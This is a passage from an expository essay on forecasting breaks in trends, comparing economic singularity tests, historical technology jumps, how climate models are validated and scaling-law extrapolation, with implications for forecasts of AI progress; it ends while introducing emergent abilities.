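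| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising | Positive |
| Hidden gains appear in industries outside IT | No broad sign of them | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which in his simulation comes when capital's share of income passes 80%. Extending the recent trend in that share gave a date of about 2100, and extending the trend in information capital gave a later one. He concluded that the singularity was a century or more away, if it was coming at all.

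The signs are more useful than the dates, because Nordhaus dated a break by extending past trends in straight lines, although his own model implies that capital's share should rise faster as growth picks up. The tests also apply to only one route to a singularity, in which computers replace labour across the whole economy. If AI first sped up the work of a few AI companies, these national statistics might not move until later. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson argued more broadly that Nordhaus had rejected only one of many possible models, though he also praised Nordhaus for setting a standard that others should meet.

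One of the negative results may now be changing. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. His lab now tracks an updated set of Nordhaus's indicators in *Tracking the economic singularity*. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output has grown at about its old pace while hours worked have grown more slowly. Firms cutting surplus hours after a downturn would produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson wanted to see several more periods of strong growth before calling the faster growth a trend.

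### Jumps in individual technologies

World history contains very few changes of growth mode, so AI Impacts looked for breaks in particular technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends and measures each jump by how many years it would have taken at the past rate of progress. It lists ten jumps that were clearly more than 100 years and another five between ten and 100 years. A broader list from the same project, with a looser standard of evidence, includes 68 jumps of more than ten years.

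The sample of trends favors technologies that improved suddenly. AI Impacts asked the public for examples of sudden progress, as Discover reported, and Grace mentions bounties still owed to people whose examples the project had used. This is a sensible way to find out whether large jumps occur, but it must overstate how often they do.

Whether a technology breaks a trend also depends on what is measured. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no jump in the trend of US deaths from the disease equal to even ten years of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the collection, about 7,000 years' worth, in energy released per kilogram of explosive. The best chemical explosives released less than twice as much as TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb released more than 3,000 times as much, even counting its full weight. But the first bombs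 released far less energy per dollar than TNT if we include the two billion dollars spent on developing them.

The history of chemical explosives gave no sign of this jump, but physicists predicted it because they had a theory of where the energy would come from and could test parts of it. A chain reaction requires each splitting nucleus to release enough neutrons to split more than one other. In 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, several groups counted the neutrons and found more than two per split. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They greatly underestimated the amount of uranium needed, but they were right that one bomb could destroy a city.

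With high-temperature superconductors, by contrast, theory did not help forecasters anticipate the break. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record rose from 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 in 1973. A new family of ceramics then raised it to about 35 in 1986 and 93 in 1987, and the 1987 increase equalled about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Many physicists had believed that theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin, so a forecaster who consulted them would have been more confident that no jump was coming than one who looked only at the trend.

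### From a list of breaks to a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of comparable cases, and forecasters often start from one before considering the details of a new case. For breaks in long trends, the base rate depends heavily on which cases we count. Roodman notes that growth accelerated markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which gives about a 0.2% chance per decade. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Counting from 1650, those breaks give a 5% to 8% chance per decade, depending on whether the first is included. If we count doublings of output instead of years, as Hanson did, a new growth mode was already overdue in 2000.

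The AI Impacts collection doesn't yield a rate by itself either, because the estimate depends directly on the size of the pool its trends came from, which is unknown. Suppose each of its 37 trends covered 100 years. Ten large jumps in those 3,700 years would imply a 2.7% chance per decade for any one trend. But if the bounties drew in nearly all the jumps from a pool of 370 similar technologies, the true figure would be 0.27% per decade. The 100 years and the 370 technologies are invented for illustration.

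Even a reliable base rate would not directly give the probability of the break forecast for AI. The jumps AI Impacts counted are mostly one-off gains in level, while the automation forecast is of a lasting rise in the growth rate, which is more like the breaks in Hanson's and Philippon's work. The base rate is also an average over cases in which nobody knew of a particular reason to expect a break. If AI systems are taking over AI research, the estimate should move away from that average, but how far depends on how much automation changes the pace of research.

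The nuclear case suggests that a good theory can supply that answer, but it was chosen because it succeeded. Physicists understood the principle of fusion power by the 1950s, and in 1955 Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that engineers would control fusion within two decades. The theory was right about the energy, but a working reactor also depended on how long a hot gas of charged particles would hold its heat, and the early machines lost heat far faster than their designers had hoped.

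## How are climate models tested for conditions never observed?

Climate scientists also have to forecast conditions outside their records. The air holds more carbon dioxide than at any time in at least 800,000 years, and the level is still rising, so nobody has measured how the climate behaves at the levels expected later this century. Researchers usually check a climate model with a hindcast, a simulation of a past period that they compare with observations. For more than thirty years, scientists and philosophers have argued about what a good hindcast implies about the future.

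### Why a good fit is not verification

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to how modellers and government agencies applied the words "verified" and "validated" to computer models that informed decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. To verify a statement is to show that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where nothing left out of the statement can affect whether it is true.

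Unlike arithmetic, ordinary statements about the world are not closed in this sense. Someone might sincerely say that she will stay at home and work on a paper if it rains tomorrow, but then go out in the rain because her mother has died. Her statement made no allowance for that. Models of the Earth have similar gaps. To simulate groundwater flow, a modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists can measure this only in some places, and drilling holes everywhere would change the rock.

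When a prediction fails, it is often unclear which assumption was wrong. Success is even harder to interpret, because several models can produce the same output. Similar fossils in Africa and South America fitted equally well with the theory that the continents had drifted apart and the theory that a vanished land bridge had once joined them. A faulty model can also appear correct because two of its errors cancel out.

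Air pollution makes this a practical problem for climate models. Small particles called aerosols reflect sunlight and alter clouds, which cools the planet by an uncertain amount. Scientists measure such influences as forcings, meaning changes in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. For gradual changes, warming is roughly

$$\Delta T = \text{TCR} \times \frac{F}{3.7}$$

where $F$ is the total forcing and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. TCR, the transient climate response, is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. The next table uses invented figures for two models, with greenhouse gases contributing 3 watts per square metre so far.

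| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 1.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total forcing so far | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Warming with greenhouse forcing of 6 and clean air | 2.4°C | 4.1°C |

The models agree about the past because, in model B, more cooling from pollution offsets a stronger response to greenhouse gases. That offset disappears once the air is clean. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found a pattern like this in real models. The more sensitive ones tended to use a smaller total forcing, which helped explain how models with very different sensitivities could all reproduce twentieth-century warming.

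Some hydrologists tried to guard against such errors by dividing their data in two. They adjusted the model to fit the first part (calibration), then compared it with the second part and called this verification. The first comparison was an out-of-sample test, but the model usually fitted poorly, so they adjusted it again until it fitted the second part too. As Oreskes and colleagues pointed out, this turned the second part into more calibration data.

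Even without such adjustments, a model that fits the present may fail later. A small input error that makes no difference over ten years may make a large one over a thousand, and the system itself may change. Oreskes and her co-authors cite a review of five models, mostly of groundwater, whose predictions researchers had checked some years later. None had been accurate. Modellers had calibrated several of them on a short series of data that did not cover the range of conditions the system could reach.

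In their view, models still had value, since agreement with observations can make a model more probable, especially if the observations are numerous and varied. But Oreskes later described a "complexity paradox" in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. Each new process makes a model more realistic but also adds quantities to estimate, which makes it harder to know what a successful test means.

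### What a fit can support

Philosophers have replied that verification was the wrong goal, because climate models are known to be false in many details. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argued that a good fit to observations may confirm that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than that the whole model is true. For example, a model could be several degrees too cold in some regions and still predict the change in global average temperature well, if the error stays the same as the planet warms.

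A model can also be accurate in ways that are irrelevant to the forecast. The climate scientist Reto Knutti notes that a model's simulated present-day temperatures have little correlation with the warming it projects. Simulating today's temperatures accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model's projections are accurate.

Climate scientists had to apply this kind of reasoning around 2020, when some new models projected much more warming than decades of earlier research had suggested. They gave those models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents this as a case of judging models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. By the same standard, predicting next year's AI models and predicting progress after AI takes over AI research are separate purposes, and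 a trend line may be adequate for only the first.

Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, list three kinds of support for a long-term projection: fit to observations, agreement with other models, and background knowledge. They say that even all three together are not strictly sufficient, but that each gives a reason to trust the projection, which further information can strengthen. Knutti (2017) points out that fit is easy to calculate, for example as the difference between simulated and observed rainfall, but that there is no agreed way to turn it into a measure of how well a model projects the future. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if the models share a mistake.

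Background knowledge matters most when the conditions are new. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, including at concentrations the atmosphere has not yet reached. Lloyd (2009), in *Confirmation and Climate Models*, argued that independent evidence for a model's parts adds support beyond the accuracy of its output. For example, a measurement of how clouds respond to warmer water could help scientists choose between two models with identical hindcasts.

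### Can data used for tuning also confirm a model?

Many climate scientists have held that data used to set a model's parameters cannot also count in the model's favour. Steele and Werndl disagree in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). They compare a family of straight lines, $y = \alpha t + \beta$, with a family of curves, $y = \alpha t^2 + \beta$. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 members.

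Suppose the readings at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, with a standard error of 1. If all 16 lines were equally probable beforehand, calibration raises the probability of $y = 2t + 1$ to 57% and spreads the rest over the other 15. To compare the families, we average the probability of the readings over all the members of each. This average is about 250 times higher for the lines than for the curves, so the same three readings that set the parameters also strongly support the lines over the curves. Using the readings for both purposes is legitimate because the average includes the members that fit badly, so a family isn't favored merely because it contains one good fit.

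Steele and Werndl discuss a study by Harvey and Kaufmann (2002), who used temperature records to estimate how much aerosols cool the planet. The records included the temperature difference between the hemispheres, which helps with this estimate because most industrial pollution is in the north. The same records also favoured models with both natural and human influences over models with human influences alone.

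This defence requires the modeller to assign the initial probabilities without using the data, which is hard once the modeller has seen them. Holding data back still has some value. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, found that cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, supports part of the case for separate test data. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, sets out conditions under which a successful prediction confirms a model more strongly than a fit to data used to build it.

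For unobserved conditions, however, another point in Steele and Werndl's 2013 paper matters more than the dispute about tuning. If two hypotheses about the future make the past data equally probable, the likelihood ratio is again 1, no matter how the researcher divided the data between tuning and testing. There may also be hypotheses nobody has thought of, and we cannot calculate how probable the data would be under those.

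Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, were pessimistic about forecasts of most climate variables, for two reasons. Forecasters can check a weather model every day, but a climate model is usually obsolete long before the date of its forecast. They also thought that matching past observations gives only "a limited kind of confidence", because the future climate will be in a state it has never been in before. They were more confident about global average temperature, where much simpler calculations of the planet's energy balance give similar results.

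### How did the early projections do?

Some climate projections are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to its last year if that came earlier. Ten projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four projected too much warming and three too little.

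A projection can fail this test even if the model's physics is perfect, because the emissions used as inputs may be wrong. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, mentions old projections that assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, while the actual figure was about 414. Emissions depend on economic growth, technology and government policy, which climate models do not predict. If a model instead simulates too much warming for a given amount of carbon dioxide, the error is in how it represents the causes of warming.

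To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, both for each projection and for the real world:

$$\text{implied TCR} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" compared the ratio of warming to forcing in 17 projections with the observed ratio, rather than rerunning the old models with actual emissions. This method relies on warming being roughly proportional to forcing, so that a model with the right physics should give the right ratio even if its emissions were wrong. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

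The most famous of these projections came from James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA and featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. Their "most plausible" scenario overestimated the later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Per unit of forcing, it therefore overestimated warming by roughly 20% (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

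Five projections matched observations only after the correction, but one, by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, matched only before it. Several models from the 1970s left out the slow absorption of heat by the ocean, which made them warm too much for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. These errors largely cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. The errors become visible only after dividing the warming by the forcing. The average skill score was 0.69 with or without the correction, where 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

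The method is less reliable when forcing changes abruptly or stops changing. In another of Hansen's scenarios, forcing was roughly constant after 2000. The ocean would still have been responding to earlier forcing, so warming continued. Dividing that warming by the small change in forcing made the implied response too high.

A similar correction could be useful for AI forecasts. Someone who forecast AI capabilities for 2026 might have misjudged how much computing power companies would buy, or how much capability that computing power would produce. Comparing capability with the computing power companies actually used would help distinguish between these two errors.

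The early projections are also a rare example of a successful forecast that a trend would break. In the early 1970s, the available records suggested that the world had been cooling for a few decades. Extending that trend would have missed the warming that followed, but modellers predicted it from the physics of carbon dioxide. Their success is better evidence for a causal model than a good hindcast, and it shows that a forecast of a break can deserve trust before the break is visible in the data.

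But conditions changed only moderately. Carbon dioxide rose from about 325 parts per million in 1970 to 405 in 2017, and a simple proportional relation works well over that range. The models' success there gives less reason to trust them at much higher concentrations or for abrupt changes.

### Tests on ancient climates

Researchers can test models further outside the modern range by simulating the distant past. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the air contained roughly 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. The world was around 6°C colder than just before industrialisation. Researchers measure the carbon dioxide in air bubbles trapped in old ice, and estimate temperatures from the chemistry of shells in the seabed. To test a model, they run it with the ice sheets, greenhouse gases and Earth's orbit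 of the time, then compare the resulting temperatures with these estimates.

The second version of the Community Earth System Model, a leading American climate model, did poorly when tested on climates of the distant past. Its developers had adjusted it partly to reproduce the warming of the twentieth century. If carbon dioxide doubles and the climate has time to settle, the model warms by more than 5°C, more than most others. In *High climate sensitivity in CMIP6 model not supported by paleoclimate* (2020), Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the early Eocene, a very warm period about 50 million years ago. The model produced temperatures above 55°C on tropical land where fossils show that forests grew. A year later, Zhu and colleagues simulated the last ice age with the same model and got about 11°C of cooling, nearly twice what the geological evidence indicates.

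The two ancient climates showed how serious this problem was, which modern temperatures had not done. Researchers could therefore see it without waiting for the next century's warming. The two climates also involved large changes in opposite directions, so an error in estimating one of them would be unlikely to explain both failures.

Tests against ancient climates are closer to out-of-sample than tests against the present climate, though researchers dispute how much the present has been built into the models. Hargreaves and Annan accept that tuning may explain some of the fit to today's climate, but note that it is difficult to tune such a complex model to many criteria at once. Stainforth and his co-authors object that knowledge of ancient climates has also guided model development, so it does not count as fresh data. The evidence is also uncertain, as estimates of carbon dioxide are much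 less precise for periods older than the oldest ice. In addition, the continents were in different places in the Eocene, and past changes in climate were mostly slower than the present one.

Researchers combine several kinds of evidence to estimate how sensitive the climate is, because no single test settles the question. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Steven Sherwood and colleagues used studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, the warming since industrialisation, and ancient climates. These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so an error in one is less likely to be repeated in the others. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that doubling carbon dioxide had about a two-thirds probability of eventually warming the world by 2.6 to 3.9°C. That range is narrower than the 1.5 to 4.5°C that a committee of American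 scientists estimated in 1979.

### Using the present to choose between futures

Researchers can look for the facts about the present climate that are relevant to a model's projections, even if most are not. One way is to use an emergent constraint, which is a relation, found across many models, between a quantity scientists can observe now and one they want to predict. They measure the first quantity in the real world and use the relation to estimate the second.

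In 2006, Alex Hall and Xin Qu published one of the clearest examples of using present-day observations to test long-term climate forecasts. When snow melts, the darker ground beneath absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming. Models gave different estimates of how strong this feedback would be over the next century. Hall and Qu found that the models with the strongest feedback during an ordinary spring also had the strongest feedback under long-term warming. Satellites can measure how much reflectivity the land loses as it warms in spring, so researchers can use those measurements to test the forecasts. The physical process is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to expect the relation to hold outside the models.

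Scientists can also use recent warming to test projections. Tokarska and co-authors (2020) found that models with faster warming in recent decades tend to project more warming in the future. The models with the hottest projections tend to overestimate recent warming, which is evidence against those projections.

Some of these relations are better explained than others. Researchers can compare a few dozen models on thousands of observable quantities, and some of these will correlate with future warming by chance. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5: do they hold for CMIP6?* (2020), Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints, mostly derived from an older generation of models, on the next generation. Nearly all of the relations became weaker, many of them substantially. The constraints themselves therefore need to be tested on models that weren't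 used to derive them.

Researchers can also run such tests by treating one model as if it were the real world. O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024) tested five methods this way in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*. They gave each method the earlier decades of a newer model's simulation as "observations", hid the later decades, and checked whether the method improved the projections of an older set of models. The methods generally improved projections of temperature, but not of rainfall.

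This lets researchers test a forecasting method decades before the real outcome is known. However, *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) records the objection that all the models differ from the real climate and share some of the same limitations. A method that works well within a set of models may therefore fail in reality. Running the same kind of test with models of AI progress could show whether early data would identify the right model, but only on the assumption that one of the models is approximately right.

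### Abrupt change in the Atlantic

Abrupt changes are much harder to forecast than gradual warming. The most discussed case is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north. The water cools there, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice add fresh water, which makes the surface water lighter and less likely to sink. If the current weakens, it brings less salt from the south, so the surface water becomes lighter still. Past some threshold, this feedback might shut the circulation down.

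One way to look for such a threshold relies on statistics instead of a detailed model of the ocean. Suppose a system is subject to random disturbances of strength $\sigma$ and returns to equilibrium at a rate $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}, \qquad \text{correlation between readings } \Delta t \text{ apart} = e^{-\alpha \Delta t}$$

As the system approaches the threshold, it recovers more slowly, and $\alpha$ falls towards zero. The system's fluctuations should therefore become larger and last longer. These changes are called early-warning signals, and they can appear while the average still looks normal.

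In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen used variance and correlation to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Continuous measurements of the circulation only began in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a substitute. Both the variance and the correlation had risen. They then assumed the simplest kind of threshold, for which $\alpha^2$ is proportional to the remaining distance, and assumed that the circulation had approached it steadily since the 1920s. Under those assumptions, $\alpha^2$ falls in a straight line, and the circulation collapses when the line reaches zero. Their central estimate was 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

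This is also trend extrapolation, although the trend is in stability and a theory determines its shape. The predicted date of collapse is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose $\alpha$ falls from 2.0 to 1.6 over a century, so that $\alpha^2$ falls from 4 to 2.56. A straight line through those two values of $\alpha^2$ reaches zero 178 years after the second. If the second value of $\alpha$ is really 1.5, the line reaches zero after 129 years, so an error of about 6% in that value moves the predicted collapse by about half a century.

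Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They questioned the assumptions of a threshold and a steady approach to it, and whether sea surface temperatures represent the circulation well enough. They also noted that ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century and that researchers have filled the gaps with statistical methods. As coverage improves, the variance of the series can change even if the ocean's stability doesn't. With different data sets and different substitutes for the circulation, the same method gave collapse dates from 2050 to 8065. They argued that nobody could reliably date a collapse this way, even if the circulation was approaching a threshold.

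Work with physical models has not produced agreement either. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), René van Westen and colleagues slowly added fresh water to a full climate model until the circulation collapsed. They proposed a different warning sign, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Observations suggested that the real ocean was moving towards the threshold, but the paper did not give a date for reaching it. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under extreme climate forcings* (2025), Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that the circulation weakened in 34 models but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface and that water had to sink again somewhere.

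Later in 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued beyond 2100 and found that the circulation became extremely weak in every high-emission run. Researchers disagree partly about how weak it has to become to count as a collapse, but their models also differ in how it responds to warming and fresh water. So although climate scientists predicted gradual warming fairly well in the 1970s, they still can't say whether or when the circulation will collapse.

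### How far does the comparison with AI go?

In an argument in the comments about AI 2027, a critic objected to the assumption that the time horizon would grow ever faster and become infinite. He compared this to climate researchers making carbon's effect somewhere between twice and infinitely as large in 2028 because of what they thought might be happening on Jupiter. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that climate change is fundamentally easier to model in a grounded, quantitative way than the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He added that even climate scientists seemed to disagree over some parameters for qualitative reasons, though he said he was far from an expert. He also defended intuitive estimates, which intelligence analysts and prediction markets rely on too.

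The forecaster didn't understand what Jupiter was supposed to represent, so the critic explained that the AI 2027 argument relied on an analogy with humans, who are not language models. Such an analogy works only if the same law applies in both cases. Scientists can learn about the greenhouse effect from Venus, for example, because carbon dioxide absorbs radiation in the same way there. People can work on projects of almost any length, but no known law lets us infer from this how quickly AI systems will acquire the same ability.

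Energy is conserved at every concentration of carbon dioxide, so if the planet absorbs more energy than it emits, the difference must warm the oceans, land and air or melt ice. A climate model can get clouds wrong, but it can't produce heat without a source, and this limits how wrong its projections can be. Models of AI research have no comparable constraint. They can include accounting rules, such as that two researchers cannot use the same chip at the same time, but those rules don't determine how many new ideas an extra million hours of AI labour would produce.

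AI forecasters also have no past case comparable to the ancient climates used to test climate models. In the ice age and the Eocene, the relevant cause changed greatly, and climate scientists have independent estimates of the result. There has been no earlier period in which AI systems did most AI research. The closest substitutes are cases in which the number of human researchers grew, but these differ in important ways, since companies can copy an AI system and run it much faster than a person works.

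A forecast of automated research resembles the attempts to date a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more than it resembles the successful projections of global warming. Both depend on feedback whose strength is hard to measure, and on a threshold that nobody has seen the system cross in modern data. The ocean is still easier to forecast, because it obeys known laws of motion and ice-age sediments contain evidence of past changes in the circulation. The early-warning statistics would not apply to AI progress, since they assume a system that returns to an equilibrium after each disturbance.

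Many AI forecasts can be tested sooner than climate projections because they concern the next few years. Testing Mitchell's 1970 projection took decades of observations to separate the warming from natural variation. Automation can also proceed in stages, and measurements along the way would test the response to automation over a limited range, much as the rise in carbon dioxide from 325 to 405 parts per million tested the climate's response.

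## How well do scaling laws predict beyond the data they were fitted to?

Before paying for a large training run, AI developers train much smaller models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to predict how the large model will perform. They can check this kind of forecast within months by comparing it with the finished model, which is an out-of-sample test.

The quantity they predict is usually the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token 10% would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022),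 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. No model can get below $E$, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and their best fit was $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

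With these values, if a developer divides the computing budget optimally between size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance to the floor. To illustrate such a fit, suppose that runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The gains are 0.30 and 0.21, so the second is 70% of the first. If the gains keep shrinking at that ratio, they will add up to 1.00, which puts the floor at 1.70 and the loss at 10,000 units at 1.94. The developer can then test the prediction by training the larger model.

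If the third run had ended at 2.20 instead, the ratio would be two thirds, the floor 1.80 and the prediction 1.98. An error of 0.01 in one small run therefore shifts the prediction at a hundred times the compute by 0.04 and the floor by 0.10.

### How the best recipe changed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws central to the field with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers mostly put their extra compute into size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained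 on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, found instead that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. This meant that Gopher was much too large for its compute budget. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. This was about 190 times the compute of the largest run in their fixed-budget experiments. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

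This tested whether the recipe could predict which model would be better, but not by how much. The predicted size of the improvement depends on the fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got different constants, including a floor of 1.82. The next table applies both sets.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
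|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| No limit on either | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Both versions predict that Chinchilla will outperform Gopher, and they give the same prediction for the small model. Their predictions differ by nearly 3% for Chinchilla and by more for the limit.

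Kaplan and colleagues got the recipe wrong even though their law fit their data well. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast a model changes during training. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the simpler explanation that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can work with. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with around ten million other parameters. Leaving them out bends the relation between compute and the best model size, and a straight line fitted to the bend is too steep. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's law using small models and counting parameters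 as Kaplan's team did, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73 and far from Hoffmann's 0.50. Changing the schedules moved the exponent slightly in the wrong direction.

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own laws would fail. Their recipe increased training data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss they thought possible with that much data. The lines for these two losses cross at about $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, which is not far above the compute used to train Gopher. They guessed that the crossing might mark the point where language models had learned all they could from text. The recipe more likely caused the crossing, because the two lines are almost parallel if data grow as fast as Hoffmann and colleagues advise.

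### Predicting the loss of large models

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate and says OpenAI made it shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data.

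A company can choose which of its predictions to publish, so a forecast registered in advance is better evidence. Marin, a group that develops AI models in the open, registered one for the largest model in its Delphi series. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the full run. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports errors of at most 0.66% in its predictions for five models trained on particle-physics data after the fit.

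In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training, not just at the end. This was a short extrapolation, because the 7-billion-parameter model was less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit.

These percentages are a little flattering, because most of the loss is floor. For Chinchilla, an error of 1% is 0.019, or about 8% of the part that training can reduce. Closing a gap of that size by scaling alone would take roughly 1.7 times the compute. (An error of 0.2% would correspond to only about 11% more compute, so Marin's forecast was still very good.)

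Forecasts get worse when the target differs from the fitted runs in more than total compute. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested Hoffmann's formula on two large sets of runs. Its average error was about 0.8% inside the fitted range, but 2.5% in one set and 5.2% in the other for models with far more parameters and data. The errors were worst where size and data were most out of proportion. Adding a single exponent,

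$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

reduced the far errors to 2.3% and 0.7%. Both formulas had looked excellent on the fitted range, explaining over 99% of the variation. Yet at the scale of the largest current models, their recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100.

Very small models are also hard to use because fitting an accurate law to them can take many training configurations at each size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only four or 16 configurations at each size, but with 256 they got an accurate one, which held for models about ten times larger. Beyond that size, repeated fits to different samples of runs gave very different floors, just as a small error did in the example with three runs.

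### From loss to ability

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. If abilities really appear this way, forecasters can't use small models' scores to predict when a larger one will succeed.

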